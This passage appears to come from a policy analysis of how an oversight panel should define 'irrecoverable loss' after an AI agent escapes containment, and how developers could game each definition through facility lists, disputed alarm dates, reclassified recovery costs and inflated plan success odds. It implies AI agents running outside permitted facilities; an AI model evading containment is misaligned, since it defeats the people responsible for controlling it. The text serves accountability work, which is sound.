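Under any of the four definitions, a developer could "contain" an agent by adding the data centre where it is running to the list of permitted facilities. The list therefore has to be fixed before the alarm.

A time limit gives the developer a reason to dispute the date of the alarm. If a hospital's first email was vague and its second, three weeks later, was detailed, the developer will say that the time limit runs from the second. The panel should set the date, using the hospital's records as well as the developer's.

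If the definition sets a cost limit, a developer can most easily evade it by classifying some of the recovery spending as something else. One that spent $1.2 billion on a response could book $300 million of it as routine security upgrades and report a recovery cost of $900 million. The panel should count all spending that would not have happened without the incident. Deciding which spending qualifies will require an accountant and some debate.

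A counterfactual definition gives developers a reason to overstate their plans' chances of success. With p at 0.05, a developer can avoid a finding of irrecoverable loss by claiming that a plan has a 6% chance of success, and distinguishing 6% from 4% would take hundreds of drills. The panel could count only responses that outsiders have watched succeed in a drill. But that would exclude the wide network disconnection, which nobody will rehearse, so the panel would have to estimate that response's chance of success without the developer's help.

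The combined definition is in one respect the easiest to game, because a loss counts only if both conditions hold. A developer can avoid a finding of loss by winning the argument about either the alarm or the plan. If the panel published its finding on each condition separately, readers could at least see which argument the developer had won.
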